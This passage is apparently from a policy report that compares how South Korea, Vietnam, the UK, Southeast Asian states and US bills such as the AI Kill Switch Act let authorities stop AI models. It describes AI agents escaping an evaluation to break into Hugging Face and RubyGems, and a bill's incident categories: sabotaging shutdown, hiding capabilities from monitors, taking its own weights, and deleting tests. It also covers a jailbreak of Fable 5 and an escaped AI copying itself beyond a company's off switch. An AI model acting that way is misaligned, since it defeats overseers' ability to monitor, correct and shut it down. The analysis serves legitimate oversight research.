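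This demand had a firmer legal basis than the one in 2024, because the 2021 rules already covered obscene content and X is plainly an intermediary for what its users post. The ministry asked X to fix Grok and remove unlawful material, a much weaker measure than suspending the chatbot.

In February 2026 the government turned some of its earlier advice into binding rules. Intermediaries must now label permitted AI-generated content and attach traceable data to it, or risk losing safe harbour. Mondaq's *AI And Accountability* explains that the rules on synthetic content cover audio and images but not text alone, so most of a chatbot's answers fall outside them. The government also gave intermediaries three hours, instead of 36, to remove content that authorities flag, as Business Standard's *Govt proposes IT rule changes to make advisories binding on tech platforms* (2026) reports.

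On 30 March the ministry went further by proposing a new Rule 3(4), under which an intermediary that ignored an official advisory could lose safe harbour. The ministry called its amendments "clarificatory and procedural", according to The Tribune's *Union Government proposes IT Rules amendments, IFF warns of expanded executive control*. But it would hardly need the rule if advisories were already binding, as that description suggests. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, called for the proposal's withdrawal and said such changes should go through Parliament.

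In August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring Rule 3(4) into force separately from the other amendments, partly to avoid repeating its difficulties with X over Grok. The ministry also planned to list which advisories would be binding.

Even if Rule 3(4) took effect as drafted, it would probably not be enough to revive the March 2024 demand. The draft covers advisories about implementing or interpreting "prescribed requirements", and the rules do not require anyone to get permission for a model. The policy adviser Dhruv Garg told Hindustan Times that rules must stay within the "four corners" of the Act that authorises them. India would need a new law from Parliament to license AI models.

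## Stop orders in South Korea, Vietnam and other countries

South Korea and Vietnam, unlike India, have passed AI statutes that let an authority issue stop orders to companies. The Korean power applies to breaches of the law, and a company that ignores an order risks a fine of about US$20,000. The Vietnamese power applies after a serious incident and expressly includes taking an AI system off the market. Other governments rely on older laws about personal data and online content, which were the basis for every actual stoppage described below.

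### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's framework law on AI, usually called the AI Basic Act, passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the world's first fully implemented "horizontal" AI law, one that applies across all industries.

Article 32 contains the safety duties for the most powerful systems. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, keep a process for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A system falls under Article 32 only if it meets three criteria:

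- Its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model reached the first threshold, but estimates put a few American models above it, including Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The second criterion may become a problem later, because a developer could argue that a two-year-old model is no longer state of the art, even if it can still do great harm.

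According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the minister can investigate after receiving a complaint or learning of an actual or suspected violation. Under Article 40(3), the minister can then issue what DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* calls "suspension or corrective orders". A Korean suspension order is directed at the violation, whereas China's suspends the service. A company that has failed to tell users they are dealing with AI can comply by adding a notice, and one without a process for handling accidents can set one up. The ministry could order a chatbot offline only if nothing less would end the breach. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists articles on investigations and fines in the amended Act, but none on withdrawal or recall.

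The maximum fine is only KRW 30 million, and IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists just three grounds for it: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a suspension or corrective order. A company that neglects its safety duties under Article 32 therefore can't be fined for it until it has also disobeyed an order about them. A company that the European Commission could fine €600 million for refusing a request about its model would risk about US$20,000 in South Korea, so its compliance with an order would have to depend on its wish to stay on good terms with the government.

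Shin & Kim report that the ministry has also announced a grace period of at least one year for most enforcement, including corrective orders, investigations and fines. According to Park, the ministry will investigate during that time only in serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. The ordinary power will therefore not be used before late January 2027. The delay is a compromise, as start-ups had complained that they were unprepared and one lawmaker had proposed a three-year postponement, while the National Human Rights Commission urged caution about any delay.

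The Act has few other grounds for an order. Unlike the EU AI Act, it prohibits no AI practices. Its "high-impact" class covers AI systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as energy, medical devices, hiring and transport (listed in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). But the ministry has interpreted the class so narrowly that, by its own account, it now includes little besides highly automated cars. The government can add areas by decree. The ministry's guidelines also treat a company that only uses AI in its own business as a protected user, so an order would go to the developer or reseller of a hiring tool, for example, and not to the employer using it.

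A foreign developer must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several thresholds. According to the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, these include KRW 1 trillion (US$662 million) in total revenue, KRW 10 billion in AI revenue, or an average of one million daily users in South Korea. The representative submits the safety results for large systems, so the ministry has at least one contact in Seoul. Park also reports that the government weighed American companies' views carefully because of the alliance and possible trade disputes. That makes a first use of Article 40 against an American model less likely.

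### DeepSeek in South Korea

Before the AI Basic Act took effect, a different Korean authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, stopped downloads of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. In late January 2025, the commission asked DeepSeek how it collected, processed and stored data. The commission's own analysis found that the service sent user information to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and did not fully comply with Korean privacy law.

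DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to South Korea's privacy law. Because fixing the service would take a long time, the country's privacy commission recommended that the company suspend it first, and DeepSeek agreed. The measure resembled a withdrawal from the app stores. New downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and anyone could still use the service through a web browser, as The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025) reported. The commission only advised users to be careful.

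DeepSeek's suspension in South Korea was formally voluntary. The commission's press release, quoted by Fortune (2025), used the words "recommended" and "accepted", and Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* still described the suspension as voluntary in November 2025. That description overstates DeepSeek's freedom to refuse, since Korea's privacy statute lets the commission order a company to stop a violation or temporarily suspend its data processing, which gave DeepSeek good reason to accept the recommendation.

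On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. DeepSeek had passed the full text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, and stopped doing so on 10 April after the commission intervened. It had also used prompts for training without offering an opt-out, which it added in March.

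The commission then issued a "corrective recommendation" that DeepSeek find a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had transferred and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) explains that such a recommendation does not bind a company at first. If the company accepts within ten days, the law treats it as having received a binding correction order, and it must report on its progress within 60 days.

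Downloads of DeepSeek's app in South Korea resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, DeepSeek had accepted the recommendations only in part. Italy's ban lasted far longer, probably because DeepSeek cooperated with the Korean commission but not with the Italian authority.

Brazil's data protection authority used a binding order in a similar way in July 2024, when it told Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI models or face a daily fine. Meta responded by switching off its generative AI tools in Brazil, although the order was about training. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and let them object.

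### Vietnam's AI Law

Vietnam's National Assembly adopted its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Much of its vocabulary resembles that of the EU AI Act, but Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) warns that the law contains many discrepancies and vague points that the government has yet to clarify.

Vietnam's rules on stopping an AI system are mainly for emergencies. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must immediately take technical measures, including suspending or recalling the system if necessary, and notify the authorities through a national AI portal. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help deal with it. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins advises companies to be ready to suspend or withdraw a system when regulators tell them to. The Ministry of Science and Technology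 leads the state's management of AI.

In South Korea, the ministry has to consider whether the company broke a rule, whereas in Vietnam a serious incident triggers the duty to suspend or recall a system, so the duty can apply even to a provider that complied with the law. The Vietnamese law also leaves the first decision to the company, which has the logs and can act within minutes but has an obvious interest in deciding that an incident was not serious.

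High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment before anyone uses them, and again after significant changes. A general-purpose chatbot is not necessarily high-risk, so many frontier models could enter the market without an assessment.

Most providers and deployers of systems that were in operation before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Under the transitional rules, the authority can still require a company to suspend or shut down one of these systems if it finds that the system could cause serious damage. The finding depends only on danger, and this power comes closest of any in this section to a test of what a model can do. It covers only these older systems, so it will end when the grace periods do.

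### Guidance in Japan and court orders in the United Kingdom

Japan's 2025 AI Act gives the government no power to stop a model. As Park notes, it promotes research and use, and relies on guidance and cooperation rather than penalties. The government can study harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which are expected to cooperate. During the January 2026 dispute over Grok's images, Japanese officials asked X to improve its safeguards, but X could have declined without breaking the AI Act.

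**The United Kingdom** has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with their developers' agreement but cannot order their withdrawal. The closest power to a stop order is in the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to restrict an online service.

The Act provides for two kinds of order. A service restriction order requires other businesses, such as payment companies, advertisers or search engines, to stop supporting the service. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to block it. This second order is for cases where a service restriction order would not prevent significant harm. Ofcom must normally show that the provider is still breaching a duty under the Act. In urgent cases it can seek an interim order by showing that a breach is likely and that the possible harm is too serious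 to wait for proof.

These orders bind companies that the provider depends on, so they can work even if the provider ignores the court. Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission no similar power. But the British duties cover search services, pornography, and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that answers one person in private, without searching the web, can fall outside all three. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok's images on 12 January 2026, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of how the British Act treats chatbots.

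### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked access to Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia's communications regulator did the same the next day. Both objected to sexual images of real people made without their consent.

Indonesia acted under its rules for online services, which forbid operators to host or facilitate prohibited content. Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act makes it an offence to send obscene material over a network. The Malaysian regulator had sent X and xAI two notices earlier in January, and found that their answers relied too heavily on users to report bad images.

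Malaysia and Indonesia told internet companies to block the service, and left it to X to show why access should be restored. Neither government needed to examine the model or prove that its developer had neglected a safety test. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. People could get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The blocks still got a result within about three weeks, by which time the European Commission had only opened its case against X.

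### Sorting the powers by trigger

The table groups these powers by what the authority must find before using them, and shows how they apply to the four test cases: a model that is hosted (A), already downloaded (B), unreleased (C), or compliant but dangerous (D).

| Trigger | Power | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an AI duty | South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes | Official supply and companies offering the model | Arguable | Only once failure to reduce a known risk becomes a breach |
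| Unlawful data use | South Korea, privacy law | Yes | Only services that handle users' data | Only if training or testing misuses personal data | By coincidence |
| Harmful content | Indonesia and Malaysia, internet law | Yes | Websites that offer the model | No | Only if it produces prohibited content |
| Harmful content | United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | If the service is covered | Covered websites | No | No, unless the service breaches an online safety duty |
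| Serious incident or risk of serious damage | Vietnam, AI Law | Yes | Official supply and companies offering the model | In principle | Yes |

The Korean entry for Case C depends on the wording of Article 32. The articles on transparency and high-impact AI apply when a company provides, or intends to provide, a product or service. Article 32 lacks that wording and refers only to an AI system above the compute threshold. A company that already sells one chatbot could therefore owe safety duties for a second, unreleased model. The counterargument is that the Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or Korean users, and a model running inside an office in California normally affects neither. That counterargument would be considerably weaker if agents escaped a test and broke into a Korean company's servers.

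Vietnam's law also has a broad scope, covering research and development as well as supply (Viet Nam News, *Law on Artificial Intelligence*), whereas China's Interim Measures exempt research. An unreleased model in a Vietnamese laboratory could therefore fall under the incident rules, though the models most likely to cause such an incident are developed elsewhere.

Case D shows most clearly how the triggers differ. In it, a chatbot that has met every requirement helps someone break into a hospital's network. Vietnam's incident rules fit this case well. The Korean ministry would have to wait until the developer knew of the risk and failed to reduce it, and the privacy commission would have no grounds to intervene. Indonesia could perhaps act because it prohibits content that disturbs public order, much as India could rely on public order under section 69A. A Malaysian case based on obscenity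 would fail.

Even Vietnam's incident rules would fit poorly if the same danger had appeared only in a laboratory test and had not yet harmed anyone. The authority could use its transitional power if the system was already operating before March 2026. For a newer model, it would have to argue that the test result was an incident or find a breach of another duty under the law.

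## How the triggers compare with those in US bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, contains a close counterpart to Vietnam's incident rules. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or switch off a powerful AI system after one of four kinds of incident, even if the company had broken no rule. Two other bills use different triggers. One would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they take part in federal testing, and the other would halt all advanced AI development until a new agency had written rules. None of the three had become law as of autumn 2026.

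### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It would bind a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

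The revenue test could exempt new models, which are usually the most capable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, Anthropic would have no duties for Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. Counting all of a company's expensive systems together, another possible reading of the test, would avoid this problem. The compute test depends on current prices, so a model that costs $120 million to train today would drop out once the same computing cost less than $100 million. The secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and then every year, and could fix these problems or move the thresholds.

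The secretary would also have 90 days to require these companies to maintain a working off switch that could stop the model from producing answers, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The EU AI Act does not expressly require an off switch for a general-purpose model, although a provider without one would struggle to show that it had mitigated systemic risks.

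After an incident, the secretary could issue an emergency order without first hearing the company. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Orders must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so they could range from suspending a few accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check by audit or inspection. The bill sets no maximum length for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

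The company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, when it would otherwise lapse. House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November, which should help him in the next Congress. President Trump is a bigger obstacle, because he suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI.

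### An incident must already have happened

The bill defines four kinds of "covered incident":

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
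- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the category covering deaths and economic damage requires harm. The loss-of-control category is extremely broad if read literally. For example, a coding agent that deletes the tests it was supposed to pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something so minor, but the company might still have to report it.

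Some of the bill's supporters describe a power that could be used earlier than its text allows. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saying that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part on the technical abilities that companies must maintain. For an emergency order, the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred".

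Suppose government testers found that a model could design a dangerous pathogen, but no user had yet asked it to. Under this bill, the secretary could not order the model offline. If the AI Office found the same thing in an evaluation, the European Commission could ask the provider to mitigate the risk and perhaps to withdraw the model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the exclusion for testing

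None of the four categories covers what happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers try to make models lie or resist shutdown, and a company might test less if it had to report every such result and risked an order because of it.

The exclusion would probably have kept the Hugging Face intrusion outside the bill as well. OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal evaluation that, according to the company, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The government could argue that this was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI would have the better argument, because the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the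 bill does not define, and a badly contained test is still structured. For the unreleased model involved, OpenAI could add that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties.

Lieu's office nevertheless said that the bill addressed the problems the intrusion had caused. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the drafters had probably written the exclusion before they knew about it. They could still narrow the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment, so that the bill protects honest testing but also covers an escape.

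EU law is somewhat better here because Article 93 has no exclusion for tests. The Commission could therefore ask for better containment if the model was already on sale in the Union. For an unreleased model, the Act's research exemption creates almost the same obstacle as the US exclusion.

### Testing before release, or a pause

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold South Korea also uses. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and "deploy" includes publishing open weights.

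The bill would require developers to take part in testing, but it sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse release. The developer would receive a report on the risks the testers found, and could put the model on sale even if the report was alarming. Testing might not even have to finish before the release, since the bill requires only participation. India's ministry, by contrast, demanded that developers get permission, though it had no test for deciding whether to grant it.

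The bill could still stop a developer that refused to cooperate. "Deploy" also covers providing access, so a company that stopped participating after release would probably have to take its model offline. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in mid-September 2026. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

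The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

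The government would not have to show that a model was dangerous before the pause applied to it. The definition of superintelligence matters even more, because the agency would supervise the destruction of any system that met it. The sponsors' summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions only systems that exceed it across most domains. If matching people on a broad range of tasks is enough, someone could argue that the ban covers models already on sale, which would then have to be recalled. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

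Senate leaders were discussing another approach that month. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block the release of a model it considers unsafe. They had not agreed on how much power the government would have.

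### The triggers side by side

| What the authority must show | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | China | US bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a duty | Article 93(1)(a); urgent orders | Article 21, plus refusal or serious circumstances; harsher orders under the Cybersecurity Law | Hawley-Blumenthal: failure to take part in testing |
| Risk found in an evaluation | Article 93(1)(b), for mitigation | No general power | None |
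| A defined incident | None | Emergency measures during a cybersecurity incident | Kill Switch Act |
| Harm already done | Not required | Not required, but severe effects increase the penalty | Kill Switch Act, for one of its four kinds of incident |
| Nothing about the particular model | None | Filing before a public chatbot launches | Sanders-Casar: a pause, then approval |

The trigger for the Commission's withdrawal power in Article 93(1)(c) depends on how a court reads that provision, so the power does not belong in a single row.

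The developer of a hosted model (Case A) can physically carry out an order under any of these laws or bills, so the triggers mainly determine when an order becomes possible. The Sanders-Casar bill would apply before release, the Commission could act on a test result, and the Homeland Security Secretary would have to wait for an incident. A Chinese regulator could act over a missing filing without assessing whether the model was dangerous.

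The Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to open weights (Case B). It may not cover a developer that only publishes model files, because a download is not obviously an API, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism". It would cover a developer that also hosts its model and earns enough from it, but that developer could not shut down other people's copies. Either the shutdown duty applies only to the copies a company runs itself, or no large company could lawfully publish its weights. The secretary could decide by rule which reading applies. The other two bills would apply before release, when the developer still has every copy, but only the Sanders-Casar bill would let the government block the release.

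In Case C, the developer uses an unreleased model internally. The Kill Switch Act does not apply, because the developer does not offer the model to anyone else. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer's duties can begin when it takes steps to start a training run. The government could therefore learn about the model and demand its weights, but could not forbid internal use. Only the Sanders-Casar pause clearly covers this case, since it applies to development itself. It is doubtful whether the European or Chinese powers cover it.

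The Kill Switch Act does not require fault, so it could apply to a model that met every legal duty and still proved dangerous (Case D), but it may apply too late. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network and gets it. The chatbot hid nothing, did not resist shutdown and pursued the goal its user gave it. The secretary would have to wait until the attack killed ten people or cost $100 million, unless a court accepted that helping a criminal was a goal the developer had not intended. The Commission could ask for mitigation once an evaluation raised serious concern, and a Chinese regulator could treat the harmful answer itself as a breach. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not help if the developer had taken part in the tests.

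### Fines, closure and prison

The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that defied an emergency order for 30 days could therefore owe up to $600 million. Ignoring the exchange rate, that is also the most the Commission could fine a provider with €20 billion of turnover for refusing a request under Article 93. From the 31st day, the US fine could exceed that amount and keep growing, whereas the Commission would probably need to make a new request and have it refused before it could fine the provider again.

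The comparison depends on the company's size, because the EU maximum rises with turnover and the US daily maximum does not. For a company with a turnover of 100 billion, the EU maximum is 3 billion, and US fines at the top rate would take 150 days to reach it. For a company with a turnover of 500 million, the smallest the US bill could cover, the EU maximum is 15 million, less than one day's fine at the top US rate. After 25 days at that rate, the US fines would equal the company's annual turnover.

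| Power | Fine | Other consequences of disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| EU, request about a model (Article 93) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the articles on models |
| EU, AI Office order about a chatbot | Daily penalties of up to about 5% of an average day's turnover | Possible blocking of websites, if the risk is serious |
| China, Cybersecurity Law (Article 69) | Up to RMB 10 million | Closure or loss of licence |
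| Kill Switch Act | Up to $20 million a day | Court action by the attorney general |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum | None |
| Sanders-Casar bill | None in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |

The largest Chinese fine in the table, roughly US$1.5 million, is less than a company would owe after two hours at the top US rate. The Chinese regulator doesn't need a larger fine because it can shut down the app. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders-Casar bill presumably means dissolving the company or ending its right to do business.

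Court action may matter more than fines under the Kill Switch Act. The attorney general could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", which would presumably include an injunction, and anyone who disobeyed it would risk punishment for contempt of court. A rich company could not simply pay a fine and keep its model online, as it perhaps could under Article 93. Fines would also take time, because the secretary must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

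### Would the kill switch work, and who might misuse it?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. Companies would have 15 days to tell the secretary about an incident that might last only hours, which supports his view. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing to do better.

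His main worry is that he thinks officials are more likely to abuse the power than to stop an emergency with it. He also raises concerns about free speech under the First Amendment. The worry about abuse is reasonable because the loss-of-control category is broad. An official who disliked a chatbot's political answers could claim that it was pursuing an unintended goal. The proportionality requirement and the appeals court should prevent such a shutdown, but the model might be offline while the court considered the case.

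The sponsors published their arguments four days before Thierer's criticisms appeared, so they were not replying to him. Their best argument against his worry about abuse is that the government can already shut models down, with fewer rules. The Commerce Department showed this in June 2026 when it issued an export-control order against two Anthropic models. Lieu's office called the order an awkward use of the law and said the government needed a "clear authority and process". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who found no coherent framework governing when officials should use such power.

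The bill's defined incidents and route to court would improve on that order. But the bill does not limit the export-control power, so an administration that could not show that an incident had occurred could still use that power instead. The sponsors would have a stronger case if the new procedure replaced the old one for shutdowns of this kind.

Thierer also argues that the bill could disadvantage American developers, because US law does not govern Chinese systems. But Chinese developers already face suspension at home, and American ones face the Commission's powers in Europe. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects companies that can reliably shut down their agents to win customers from those that cannot. If he is right, the duty would cost companies little, but they would also have a commercial reason to build the switch without a law.

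Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers' proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. The Kill Switch Act does identify who decides, but the other two objections are fair. The bill regulates an "artificial intelligence system", which could mean a single chatbot or the model behind hundreds of products, and its loss-of-control category could justify an order over almost any unexpected behaviour.

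The practical problem is how to carry out an order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) concludes that US authorities could not lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough, partly because they might not find the computers it was using and partly because data centres have backup power. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide rather than on how to carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act is a partial exception, because it would require companies to build and maintain the means of shutdown in advance. But a company's off switch works only on computers the company controls, so it would not stop a system that had copied itself to someone else's.

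## Speed against the right to be heard

In June 2026 a US order took two Anthropic models offline within hours, before any court or independent body had looked at the evidence. The European Commission and the Chinese regulators can also stop a model before its developer has had a full chance to object, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the same power. An authority that moves this fast may prevent serious harm, but it omits or postpones much of due process, the set of protections against arbitrary official decisions. Due process has six main parts:

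- Notice: the authority tells the company what it plans to do before doing it.
- Reasons: the authority explains which facts and which law it relies on.
- A hearing: the company can answer, in writing or in person.
- An independent decision-maker: someone other than the investigator decides.
- Court review: a judge can cancel the order.
- A time limit: the order ends on a known date unless the authority justifies it again.

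Only some of these safeguards slow an authority down. Notice, a prior hearing and finding an independent decision-maker all take time. Writing reasons takes an hour or two, because an authority that has decided to act must already have some. Court review and a time limit need not delay the order. Urgency can therefore justify postponing a hearing, but it is a weak justification for omitting reasons or an end date.

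### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from accessing them, and it shut both models off for everyone. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company with immediate effect. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

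The order had few of the six parts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The think tank CEPA reports Anthropic's claim that officials gave the company a 90-minute ultimatum. Neither Anthropic nor Harvard Law Review mentions an expiry date. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the government had.

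Amazon researchers had found a prompt that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called the finding minor, but David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. In Anthropic's tests, every model it tried could write the same exploit code,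 including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but outsiders could check this claim fairly easily. If the claim is right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere throughout the 19 days.

### The argument for acting first

The case for acting before a hearing is that serious harm from a model can spread in hours, a hearing takes longer, a mistaken suspension can be undone, and later review corrects errors. Courts have accepted this reasoning for other products. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue for damages afterwards if the meat had been good.

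Harm can spread through computer networks in hours. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted British hospitals, and it was far less adaptable than an AI agent that can look for new weaknesses. Other dangers develop more slowly, since someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen still needs time in a laboratory. An authority's speed also matters only once it knows of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May 2026 and the public found out in September, so a two-day hearing would have made little difference.

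Whether a hearing takes too long depends on the kind of hearing. A full one can be slow even when the order is urgent. In its competition case against the chip company Broadcom, the Commission sent its objections on 26 June 2019 and ordered interim measures 112 days later. But it gave TikTok only two days to respond over TikTok Lite, and a shorter exchange can still be useful. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had already published its main factual defence, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Officials could have heard that defence in an hour's phone call and asked government testers to check it over the weekend.

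#### Can a suspension be undone?

A company can switch a hosted model back on, but that does not undo what happened while it was off. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, yet hospitals cancelled procedures and airlines took days to recover. Suspending a model is somewhat less dangerous, because it removes one service rather than crashing whole computers.

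The harm from losing a model depends largely on what customers use it for. A hospital that uses it to summarise patient records can go back to reading the records, which is slower. A bank that uses it to screen payments for fraud must either delay payments or let them through with weaker checks. A security team might lose the model while fighting an intrusion. CEPA argues that the June order hurt defenders, and cites the security expert Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon research and concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity.

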